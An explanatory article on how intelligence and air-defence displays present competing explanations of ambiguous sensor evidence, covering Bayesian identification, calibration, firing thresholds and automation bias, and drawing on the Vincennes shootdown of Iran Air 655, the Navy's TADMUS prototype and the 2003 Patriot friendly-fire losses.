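# Showing Competing Explanations of Ambiguous Sensor Evidence in Intelligence and Targeting Aids

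## What these displays show and what the numbers mean

A competing-hypothesis display shows two or more possible explanations, or hypotheses, for the same evidence and indicates how well supported each one is. These displays matter to warship crews, air-defence operators, soldiers and intelligence analysts because their evidence often fits more than one explanation, but many of their aids show only one. Much of the subject concerns combat identification, which means deciding whether a detected object is friendly, neutral or hostile, and what type it is.

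Suppose a warship's radar detects an aircraft flying towards the ship. The ship sends a radio query, but the aircraft's transponder, a device that should reply automatically with an identifying code, does not respond. The aircraft could be an airliner with a faulty transponder, a fighter on an attack run, or a friendly military aircraft with its transponder off. The ship's computer opens a track, which is its running record of one detected object, and must display something about that track on an officer's screen.

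### Forms of display

The simplest display shows one label, which can express some doubt. *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999), an analysis for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, uses five labels: "hostile", "unknown-assume enemy", "unknown evaluated", "unknown-assume friend" and "friend". An officer who reads "unknown-assume enemy" knows that the identification is uncertain, but the display does not show whether the rival explanation is an airliner or an allied patrol aircraft.

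A label can also come with a confidence score, such as "fighter, 58%". Software that finds objects in images usually works this way. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) explains that these models by default output a score only for the most likely class, and that the software's final stage must be altered to recover the others. Even then, most models score each class separately, so the scores may not add up to 100%. A designer who wants to show alternatives may therefore have to do more than display the numbers the software already produces.

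With a full set of probabilities, the screen can show a ranked list: fighter 58%, airliner 29%, friendly military aircraft 13%. Someone must then decide how many candidates to show. One option is to show every candidate above a fixed probability. Another is to show a prediction set, a list that should contain the true candidate in a chosen share of cases.

The screen can also list the evidence for and against each explanation, with or without percentages. Under "fighter," the officer reads that the aircraft has not answered the ship's query and is heading for the ship. Under "airliner," the officer reads that most aircraft in the area are airliners, but that airliners rarely fail to answer. The list takes longer to read than a number, but an officer who knows that the ship's query equipment has been unreliable all morning can see that the entry about the missing answer is doubtful.

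### Bayes' rule and the radar contact

The percentages in the ranked list come from Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how new evidence should change a probability. It needs two kinds of input. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before anyone counts the new evidence. The likelihood is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two for each hypothesis, and dividing each product by the total of all the products, gives the posterior, the probability after the evidence:

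P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ [sum of the same product over every listed hypothesis]

If several items of evidence are independent of each other given the hypothesis, their likelihoods multiply. The figures below do not describe a real stretch of sea.

| | Airliner | Fighter | Friendly military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Likelihood of no transponder reply | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
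| Likelihood of a heading towards the ship | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Product of the three | 0.0054 | 0.0108 | 0.0024 |
| Posterior | 29% | 58% | 13% |

The fighter is the most probable explanation, although only one aircraft in fifty here is a fighter. Airliners are 45 times as common as fighters, but silence is 45 times as likely from a fighter as from an airliner, so after the silence alone each has a probability of 41%. The heading is twice as likely from a fighter as from an airliner. This makes the relative posterior strength of fighter against airliner, meaning how much more probable one is than the other given the evidence, 2 to 1. Silence is strongly diagnostic here, meaning that it is much more likely under one hypothesis than under the others. The heading is weak evidence for a fighter and does not help distinguish an airliner from a friendly military aircraft.

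If all the inputs are right, 58 of every 100 contacts that behave like this one are fighters. The top-ranked explanation, that the contact is a fighter, is wrong for the other 42, most of which are airliners.

Military systems carry out this calculation. A NATO standard for combining identification data sets out a version of it, which Bodenmüller described for Airbus Defence and Space in *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (2018). Software looks up each sensor's report in a stored table of likelihoods, translates the results into a common list of object classes and multiplies them. Then it applies the prior, called the "force mix ratio", which is the relative expectation of meeting each class in the area. Operators can see the posteriors and can get an alert when two sources conflict, for instance when one report makes a class very likely and another makes it very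 unlikely. *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities* (Stroscher and Schneider, 2000) describes an earlier prototype from a German air-defence control centre, which recommended an identity to the operator and explained how it had reached that recommendation.

### How sound arithmetic misleads

Small changes to the inputs move the radar contact a long way.

| Version of the example | Airliner | Fighter | Friendly military |
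|---|---|---|---|
| As first calculated | 29% | 58% | 13% |
| Heading counted twice | 18% | 73% | 8% |
| Fighter's prior cut to 0.002, airliner's raised to 0.918 | 61% | 12% | 27% |

Software can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose the ship's own radar reports an aircraft's heading, and a second ship watching the same aircraft reports it again over a data link. If the software treats the two reports as independent, the probability that the aircraft is a fighter rises from 58% to 73%, although nobody has learned anything new. Ben-Bassat (2013), in *Taxonomy, Structure and Implementation of Evidential Reasoning Models*, warns of this "artificial compounding of redundant information" and asks that a system integrate new findings with the old ones instead of just adding them. Independent evidence does help a lot, which makes it tempting to treat all evidence as independent. In an invented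 example of Ralston's, going from four mediocre sensors to seven cuts the share of friendly aircraft labelled hostile from about 1% to 0.2%, while the system still catches half of the true hostiles. That gain depends on the new sensors being uncorrelated with the old.

The fighter probability depends on a prior that the officer may not see. If fighters were ten times rarer, the same silence and heading would give a fighter probability of 12%, and the airliner would lead. Somebody has to supply the prior, usually from intelligence about which forces are in the area, and it can go out of date within days as a campaign goes well or badly. An officer who sees only "fighter, 58%" cannot tell whether the figure was calculated with last week's prior.

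The true explanation may be missing from the set the system can show. Suppose the contact is a private light aircraft with no transponder, which is not on the list. It gets no share, and the three listed explanations still add up to 100%. Now suppose it is added with a prior of 0.01, taken from the airliner's share, and is assumed to stay silent nine times in ten and head for the ship as often as an airliner does. The light aircraft then gets 13%, and the fighter falls to 51%. The division in Bayes' rule also hides a bad fit. If every likelihood in the example were a hundred times smaller, so that none of the three explanations accounted for the evidence well, the posteriors would be the same. Bodenmüller therefore requires that the classes be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, and one of his example lists of aircraft types ends with "other air target". This helps, but someone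 still has to specify how an "other" is likely to behave.

The choice of formula can determine which hypotheses an operator sees, even when the evidence and the list of hypotheses are fixed. Sudano (2015), in *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events*, describes a combat-identification case at Lockheed Martin in which the operator sees every identity with a probability above 4.55%. The system starts with belief mass, which is support that it can assign to a set of hypotheses without dividing it among them, and must convert this into ordinary probabilities. Of the five conversion formulas Sudano compares, three display all four identities (friend, neutral, unknown and hostile), one displays three, and one displays only friend and neutral. This last formula drops "hostile" from the screen because it assigns it a probability of 3.9%, compared with 10.5%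 under the most familiar formula. An operator would find it hard to guess that the difference came from the conversion and not from the sensors.

A ranked list for one object can also conflict with the best account of the whole scene. In an example from Levitt (2013), *Probabilistic Conflict Resolution in Hierarchical Hypothesis Spaces*, two hypotheses rely on the same item of evidence, which can belong to only one of them. The stronger hypothesis has a probability of 0.52 on its own. But when Levitt scores complete and consistent interpretations of the situation, the one containing that hypothesis gets 0.36, and the one that assigns the evidence to its rival gets 0.49. An officer who took the top hypothesis for each object in this example would end up with the less probable interpretation of the scene.

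### Calibration, and why a score need not be a probability

Calibration is how closely a system's stated probabilities match how often its outputs are correct. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025), written at the British defence company QinetiQ, gives the simplest case, in which ten items all have a confidence of 0.7, seven turn out to be correct, and the system is therefore perfectly calibrated on that set. A single contact can't show whether a system is calibrated, because a "58%" probability that an aircraft is a fighter is compatible with it being one or not. Engineers therefore have to collect many past outputs, group them by confidence, and compare each group's confidence with the share that were correct.

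An aid can be well calibrated without being useful. A system that assigned every contact the prior probabilities, regardless of the sensor data, would be well calibrated if the prior was right, but it would not help users tell one contact from another.

The usual test is also too weak for a screen that shows several explanations, because most researchers check only the top-ranked class. Suppose the screen shows 58% fighter, 29% airliner and 13% friendly military, but the correct figures are 58%, 40% and 2%. Checking only the top class would not reveal the error, and the officer would badly underestimate the chance of killing civilians. Lane notes that calibration of the entire list can matter in safety-critical uses, where the right action depends on less likely outcomes with severe consequences.

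The scores from an image classifier often fail even the weak test. A neural network's last layer produces one unrestricted number for each class. The softmax function raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each number and divides by the sum, so the results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. For three classes, raw outputs of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. Doubling the raw outputs to 4, 2 and 0 changes the results to 87%, 12% and 2%. The ranking stays the same, so both versions would make the same mistakes, but the second gives its top class a much higher score. Nothing in the function ties these percentages to how often the network is right.

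A classifier's scores can be far from the true probabilities. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, trained a network to tell vehicles from animals in small colour photographs and compared its scores with the truth on 10,000 test images. The scores were much too close to 0 and 1. The researchers fitted a correction that raises the odds to the power 0.17 and multiplies the result by 0.89, which turns a score of 0.99 for "vehicle" into a probability of about 66%. Systems that use Bayes' rule can also be poorly calibrated. Lane relays the observation that the naive Bayes classifier is poorly calibrated because it treats every item of evidence as independent, as the radar example does.

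Engineers can correct the scores with fresh data, as Franck and colleagues did, but the correction holds only while conditions stay similar. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection under changed conditions, calibration often fails when the images differ from those in training, and the error can vary with class, scale or region. For target recognition in radar images, *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists viewing angle, background and scene clutter among the causes of inaccurate confidence, and any of these can change from one operation to the next.

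Franck and colleagues also tested objects of a type not on the list. They kept all birds and aeroplanes out of both the training and the correction, then included them in the test images from the 3,501st onwards, expecting the corrected scores to go wrong. Their remedy is a running statistical check that compares predictions with outcomes and raises an alarm when the two diverge. The check requires somebody to find out soon afterwards what each object really was, which is easy enough for a photograph but may be impossible for an aircraft that turned away at long range.

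### How probable is probable enough to fire?

A perfectly calibrated 58% still leaves the officer with the question of what to do. The answer depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let p be the probability that the contact is hostile, C_wrong the cost of shooting at an aircraft that is not hostile, and C_miss the cost of letting a hostile one through. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wrong. Holding fire has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Firing is the cheaper course when

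p > C_wrong ÷ (C_wrong + C_miss)

If shooting down an airliner and missing an attacker are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and 58% is enough to justify firing. If shooting down an airliner is ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 91%. At 58%, firing makes sense only if shooting down an airliner is less than about 1.4 times as bad as missing an attacker. The formula leaves out the option of waiting, sending a warning and looking again, which may well be best if there is time.

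Ralston applied the same reasoning to all five labels, with invented penalties and four invented sensors. When 90% of contacts were friendly, the "hostile" label required a combination of sensor readings at least 81 times as likely from a hostile as from a friend, which corresponds to a 90% posterior probability that the contact is hostile. Only 0.06% of friends received the label, but so did only 13% of true hostiles, and most of the other hostiles were labelled "unknown-assume enemy". When 99% of contacts were friendly, the required ratio rose to about 890. The strongest evidence for a hostile that the four sensors could produce had a ratio of only 270, so "hostile" was never the label with the lowest expected penalty. Ralston took this to mean that "never engage" can be an appropriate rule late in a successful air campaign.

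The process in the NATO standard includes such a step. Software multiplies the posterior probability of each class by a value from a loss table, adds up the results for each possible label and recommends the label with the lowest total. Bodenmüller allows for different tables in different circumstances, such as when the alert state moves from peace to tension or an aircraft enters a self-defence zone. If command judges missing an attacker to be ten times as bad as a wrongful shot, the threshold falls to 9%, and the software labels the contact from the second table "hostile", although it is 61% likely to be an airliner and only 12% likely to be a fighter. The label then reflects a policy about risk, and an officer who reads it as what the aircraft probably is will be wrong more often than right, even though the software is working correctly.

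### Over-trust and automation bias

Over-trust is relying on an aid more than its accuracy warrants. Relying on it too little is also a failure, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the traditional names for these failures, "misuse" and "disuse". It argues that a test of people who work with AI must count both the errors they catch and the correct outputs they leave alone, because someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score if only caught errors counted.

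Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output instead of checking the evidence oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how, in fields such as aviation, it leads people to overlook problems that the system failed to flag and to act on its incorrect advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, describes a way to measure the second error by counting the cases in which a wrong output led a person to abandon a judgement that was right at first. Because the bias concerns how a person reaches a decision, it can be present even when the aid is excellent and an officer who accepts its labels without checking the evidence is making correct decisions.

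A displayed probability can mislead in two ways that call for different remedies. In one, the officer reads the number correctly but the number is miscalibrated. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested how people cope with this. It showed 200 participants an AI's answer to a visual puzzle along with its confidence, and asked whether the answer was right. The puzzle had no solution, so the confidence was the only usable clue. Participants who had an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers during the first ten of fifty trials, but only 19% during the last ten. When high confidence signalled a wrong answer, 44% of participants failed to adjust. People can thus learn to discount the scores of a consistently overconfident AI, but these participants found out immediately after every trial whether they had been right. Officers watching real contacts seldom get such quick and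 repeated feedback, so engineers need to make sure the number is well calibrated.

In the other, the number is sound but the person misreads it. In *Belief digitization*, Johnson, Merchant and Keil found across eight studies that people tend to treat uncertain information as simply true or false when they draw further conclusions from it. Suppose the officer must now estimate whether the contact will turn away before it comes within missile range. A fighter would do so 10% of the time, and either of the other aircraft 90% of the time. Weighing all three explanations gives a 44% chance that it turns away. An officer who reads "fighter, 58%" and then assumes the aircraft is a fighter will put the chance at 10%. Better calibration of the 58% would not prevent this error.

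## The USS Vincennes and the Navy's display of evidence for and against a threat

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The mistake helped prompt a US Navy research programme, which produced a display of competing hypotheses that gave officers reasons instead of probabilities.

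### The last seven minutes of Flight 655

When the airliner took off, the Vincennes was already firing at small Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. After one of its guns jammed, the ship had to make sharp, high-speed turns to keep the other aimed at the boats. Books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre, where officers direct the fighting. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed what followed from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

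The airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas. Civil and military aircraft shared the airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14s there. An operator on the Vincennes first labelled the airliner "unknown-assumed enemy". About three minutes after take-off, the crew member in charge of identification reported a military transponder code that US intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s, but the airliner was sending only a civilian code. He had left his query equipment aimed at Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so the military code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. A colleague then tagged the track "F-14" on the ship's large screens.

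Most of the other cues fitted both explanations, so they did little to distinguish them. The aircraft did not answer repeated warnings, but the investigators thought that its pilot was probably too busy with the climb and with air traffic control to listen to the distress frequency. The captain, Will Rogers, had seen other airliners keep to the centre of the airway. This aircraft was three to four miles off the centre, but still inside the airway, which was 20 miles wide. The ship detected no radar signals from it, but F-14s could fly with their radars off. The civilian code was also weak evidence, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used such codes and followed commercial routes.

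The Navy's recent encounters were also a poor guide to the prior probability that an aircraft was an airliner. In the previous month, US ships in the area had issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But more than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf region. Ships challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious, so the challenges were weak evidence of how common airliners were.

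The altitude reports were wrong. The ship's computers showed the aircraft climbing from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. Yet 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, the crew member who passed track information to the officers began to report that it was descending, as an attacker might. Three others supported him, though it is not clear that they reached this view independently. If they did not, Rogers was hearing one error several times, much as software can count the same sensor report twice.

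The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched could show an aircraft's position, course and speed, with a short text tag, but not its current altitude. Each console showed altitude as a number on a small readout, so an officer had to remember the last figure to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The large screens also drew the airway as a single line, slightly west of its centre, and did not show its width.

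One officer did propose the right explanation, jumping up and saying "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it. But the large screens did not show this possibility beside the "F-14" tag. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two crew members thought the same aircraft was a regular airline flight. Rogers let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point at which he had said he would engage, and fired when it was 10 miles away, less than four minutes after he learned of a possible threat.

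### What the investigators concluded

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, found that the ship's radar and weapons system, Aegis, had worked as designed. He thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Fogarty drew on the advice of Navy medical officers, who suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that once the crew member reporting the altitude believed the aircraft was an F-14, he may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action. He asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to make the query equipment follow a selected aircraft automatically.

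The senior officers who reviewed his report disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal", and that the captain's air-warfare adviser could have disproved it by glancing at the readout in front of him. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that altitude would have been decisive. He also thought that without the F-14 report the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and the crew would probably have acted the same way.

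This disagreement matters for display design. If Crist was right, a clear altitude trend on the large screen might have saved the airliner. But in Crowe's view, Rogers was treating the aircraft as hostile until someone proved otherwise, so the display would have had to give him good reason to think it was harmless.

### The programme and its prototype

The Navy's programme was called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Program Study* (Riffenburgh, 1991) describes it as a joint effort of a Navy research centre in San Diego and a training centre in Orlando. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) traces it to the Vincennes shooting and the 1987 attack on the frigate USS Stark. The Stark's captain held fire against an approaching aircraft that he did not believe was a threat, and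 members of his crew died. A useful aid therefore had to help officers recognise attackers as well as airliners. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) mentions only the Vincennes shooting, which it misdates to 1986.

The researchers wanted the aid to suit the way experienced officers already think. An earlier analysis of 14 real incidents had identified 103 judgements about what was happening. According to Hutchins and colleagues, officers reached about 87% of them by feature matching, or recognising a situation as similar to one they had met before. They reached the other 13% by story generation, or building an explanation that connects incomplete or seemingly conflicting facts. The researchers considered formal decision analysis too slow for such work because it requires a person to list options, weight criteria and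 calculate scores.

The researchers also ran six pairs of officers through four simulated scenarios with existing displays. Each pair was a ship's commanding officer and its tactical action officer, the two people responsible for combat decisions. On average, the pairs carried out only half of the actions that the rules of engagement required. Officers forgot whether aircraft were climbing or descending, confused track numbers and kept their first assessment of an aircraft despite new information. They wrongly engaged only two aircraft, both fighters. The researchers counted these engagements as errors because the officers had skipped required steps, which does not necessarily mean the officers should have held fire.

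Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe the six modules of the resulting prototype:

- **Track summary** gave the selected aircraft's current course, speed and altitude, along with the system's own assessment of whether it was a threat.
- **Track history** drew the aircraft's altitude and range over time, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's. An officer could see a climb or descent without remembering any figures.
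- **Response manager** showed the planned responses as bars on a range scale, which marked the earliest and latest points at which each would work.
- **Comparison to normal values** used coloured squares to show whether each measurement fitted the typical values for a threat or a non-threat.
- **Track priority listing and alerts** ranked the aircraft that most needed attention.
- **Basis for assessment** laid out the evidence behind the system's assessment of the selected aircraft.

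### Basis for assessment

This last module came from research on jurors. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie had found that jurors organise the evidence in a trial into a story, which determines their verdict. This account is known as explanation-based reasoning. In the Navy's version, the system tries to build an explanation for each possible conclusion about an aircraft. Each explanation has to account for every piece of data, and where a piece does not fit, the system adds an assumption that would make it fit.

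For a given assessment, such as "threat" or "non-threat", the officer saw the supporting evidence, the counter-evidence, the missing information and the assumptions needed to accept it. The table is a hypothetical example of how such a module might have arranged some of the facts about Flight 655.

| | Threat | Non-threat |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting evidence | Came from an F-14 base; heading for the ship; no answer to warnings | Climbing; inside an airway; civilian code |
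| Counter-evidence | Climbing; inside an airway; civilian code | Came from an F-14 base; heading for the ship; no answer to warnings |
| Unknown | Type of aircraft; weapons carried | Type of aircraft; weapons carried |
| Assumptions | It is armed and is using the code and the airway as cover | Its crew cannot hear the warnings, and a scheduled flight is running late |

With only two conclusions, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so the assumptions add the most. They show what an officer would have to believe and suggest what to check. Morrison and colleagues give the example of an officer who notices that "threat" depends on the aircraft carrying a weapon, and sends a friendly aircraft to look. Rogers had no aircraft close enough to look, but his crew had the airline schedules in the room.

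The table leaves out the military transponder code because the ship's main computer never attached that code to the track. A module that drew on the computer's data would have left it out too, and might have led an officer to question the report he had heard, but only if he looked at the module. The consoles already showed the correct altitude, and the officers who needed it trusted what they heard instead.

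The designers listed evidence this way for several reasons. Officers who tried early versions wanted to see the raw data before deciding to engage, so that they could check the system's conclusion. Hutchins and colleagues distinguish between a "command" display, which tells people what to do, and a "status" display, which shows what is known and why an action might make sense. They cite research in which people understood a system's condition more accurately with a status display. The designers also worried about confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. People tend to form a few hypotheses early and find it hard to add more, and the designers hoped that visibly listing the counter-evidence would make it harder to ignore.

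These are good arguments for showing reasons, but they do not rule out showing probabilities as well. An officer may not have time to carry out a formal analysis in four minutes, but a computer can apply Bayes' rule almost instantly. A more serious obstacle is that the rule needs priors and likelihoods, and nobody could estimate many of these well in the Gulf in 1988.

Leaving out the numbers has a drawback too, because it hides how strong each item of evidence is. In the earlier radar example, the missing transponder reply was much stronger evidence for a fighter than the heading was, but a plain list would give each one line. The module also assumed a fixed set of conclusions and treated each item as pointing to just one of them, whereas a real cue can fit several explanations to different degrees. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, the intelligence method covered later, allows for this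 by scoring every item against every hypothesis.

### The test with eight teams

Morrison and colleagues tested the prototype in a simulator with eight expert teams. Each team worked through four peacekeeping scenarios crowded with ambiguous aircraft. The teams used only the existing displays in two scenarios and had the prototype as well in the other two. The researchers varied the order of the scenarios and conditions between teams.

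At set moments, the researchers asked each team which tracks mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. With the prototype, teams identified significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario. The difference was small late in the scenario, perhaps because the important tracks had become obvious. Teams with the prototype were also significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats.

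The prototype made no difference to how many aircraft the teams warned or illuminated with fire-control radar, the radar that guides the ship's weapons. Several experts who scored the runs argued that these counts might be a poor measure, because both actions are provocative and a commander may be right to hold back. Morrison and colleagues add that officers with a clearer picture might feel comfortable waiting. That is plausible, but if so, the counts are weak evidence of whether the aid improved the officers' judgement.

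The results suggest that the prototype as a whole helped experienced officers notice important aircraft sooner and respond to attackers in time, which is progress on the kind of mistake made on the Stark. The evidence that it would help prevent a mistake like the Vincennes's is much weaker, because none of the reported measures counted attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft. Officers had seldom wrongly engaged anything in the earlier simulations, so even if such attacks had been counted, they were probably too rare for the experiment to show a reduction.

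The experiment also cannot show that the basis for assessment module caused the improvement, because the researchers lacked the resources to test the modules separately. Observers checked once a minute whether the officers were attending to the prototype, and they were in 66% of the checks. The officers mostly watched the top half of the screen, which held the track summary, the track history and the response manager. Teams also had less need to clarify aircraft speeds, altitudes and electronic signals with each other, and modules other than basis for assessment supplied that information. The gains may well have come from quick access to basic facts and reminders of what to do next.

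The evidence lists may have been useful even though officers used them little. Morrison and colleagues report that officers settle 87% of their assessments by recognising a pattern and only about 12% by building a story, so they would seldom need a module designed for stories. But those rare cases may be the ones in which a mistake kills everyone aboard an airliner. Officers rated the module highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, and said it helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to use it. Rogers had conflicting data but very little time. Morrison and colleagues also expect such a display to be especially valuable to less experienced officers, but they tested it only with expert teams.

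After the test, the researchers added an integrated map to the prototype, which officers had asked for, and removed the comparison to normal values, which officers neither liked nor used as intended. They kept the "basis for assessment" feature.

### Later guidelines for threat displays

Experienced Navy personnel later judged the system's method for assessing and ranking threats too simple. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher) summarises the studies that followed and proposes a new display. The studies identified 18 cues that air-defence personnel use. Six carried the most weight, and all six had been factors in the Vincennes incident: where the aircraft came from, its transponder mode, intelligence reports, its altitude, how close it was to an airway, and its radar emissions.

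Participants began by guessing the type of aircraft, which brought to mind a template of how it should behave. They then checked the cues in a fairly fixed order. When a cue did not fit, they might change their threat rating, but they fitted the conflicting data into the template they had, sometimes with an explanation for the mismatch. The researchers found no evidence that they switched to a different template. The Vincennes crew's attachment to the F-14 identification therefore looks more like an extreme case of a normal habit than an exceptional failure under stress.

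The researchers built an algorithm that imitates this process and rates threat from 1 to 7. Its ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced participants, and it rated enemy aircraft as more threatening than friendly ones. This agreement doesn't show that the ratings are accurate, because an algorithm that imitates officers' reasoning may also reproduce their mistakes.

Liebhaber and Feher give seven guidelines for displaying the results. The display should:

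1. open a threat window near the selected track on the map;
2. show the threat rating graphically, with the words "high", "medium" or "low" instead of a number;
3. show how the rating has changed over time;
4. list every cue the algorithm uses, with its actual value;
5. put the most important cues first;
6. show how much each cue raises or lowers the rating;
7. provide a separate list of tracks in order of threat.

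The sixth guideline fixes a weakness of the earlier evidence lists by showing how much each cue affects the threat rating. In the proposed window, a bar to the left of a cue shows how much it raises the rating, and a bar to the right shows how much it lowers it. An officer can see, for example, that altitude is affecting the rating more than radar emissions are. But the bar lengths depend on weights derived from officers' judgements, not on how often real attackers and airliners behave in each way.

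Liebhaber and Feher avoid numbers for the overall rating because the officers they consulted regarded threat as a fuzzy, subjective concept and felt that a number would imply false precision. That concern is reasonable, but officers can also trust a word too much. Engineers can check whether a probability is well calibrated, but they can't do the same for "medium" unless someone defines it. A threat rating also combines how likely an aircraft is to be hostile with how much harm it could do. "Medium" could describe an aircraft that could be an airliner or a fighter, or one that is certainly hostile but poorly armed, and an officer might want to respond differently to each.

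The proposed window also does less than the basis for assessment display to show rival explanations. It shows evidence that raises or lowers a single rating but does not list the assumptions behind each conclusion. An earlier study that Liebhaber and Feher cite recommended letting operators compare alternative hypotheses and showing them how common certain events are, but neither idea is among the seven guidelines. The guidelines are based on interviews, earlier research and the studies of how officers assess threats. Liebhaber and Feher did not test whether officers make better decisions with the new window.

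## Patriot in 2003 and later friendly fire: when the operator sees one classification

US Army Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In both cases the software misclassified the aircraft and the crews acted on that classification, whereas the Vincennes crew misread the situation even though their computer had the right data.

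In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot; in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is much more likely.

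### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles picked it up as it began its descent. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what a Royal Air Force board of inquiry found. Patriot's software compared the track's flight profile with stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The battery also sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query to the Tornado's transponder and got no reply. The track now met every criterion, and the crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules of engagement allowed. Both men on board the Tornado were killed.

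US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board named eight contributory factors. The last column of the table is a judgement about display design, which the board did not consider.

| Factor | What went wrong | Could showing alternatives have helped? |
|---|---|---|
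| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the known Iraqi threat | Partly, by showing that an aircraft fitted too |
| Rules of engagement | They did not stop crews from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft | No |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to engage early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms | Partly, by giving a reason to wait |
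| Battery working alone | Its communications equipment was still on its way from the US | No, and the display would have had less evidence to show |
| IFF procedures | The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used | Partly, by showing that nobody had made this check |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the aircrew did not know about | Partly, by listing a dead transponder as an explanation |
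| Routing | Planners had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were | No |
| Instructions to aircrew | They were misleading about flying without IFF | No |

The board thought that a better picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. Their screen did not show that possibility. The battery had no data link to provide the better picture. However, the Tornado was following published speed and height procedures for its return, and software could in principle have stored those procedures and compared the track with them.

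Whether percentages would have helped depends on the inputs. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 coalition sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. Suppose the same ratio held for anti-radiation missiles, one friendly flight in 50 matched the broad criteria at some point, and one in 20 failed to answer a query. If the last two were independent, one friendly flight in 1,000 would do both, and there would be four such aircraft for every real missile. The screen should then read "friendly aircraft, 80%". If engineers tightened the criteria until only one friendly flight in 1,000 matched them, a missile would become the more likely explanation, at 83%.

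If the engineers had kept the broad criteria but assumed that IFF failed only once in 1,000 flights, the screen would have shown "missile, 93%", and a crew trained to trust the system would have had even less reason to hesitate. This worry is realistic because the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises. A display that treated a missing IFF reply as near-proof of a missile would have given crews false confidence, even though the equipment problem was known.

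### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby, which let the system stay in automatic mode without firing and gave commanders a second look at each track. On 2 April the arrangement failed, and a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found White's jet. Hawley does not say how much time the crews had.

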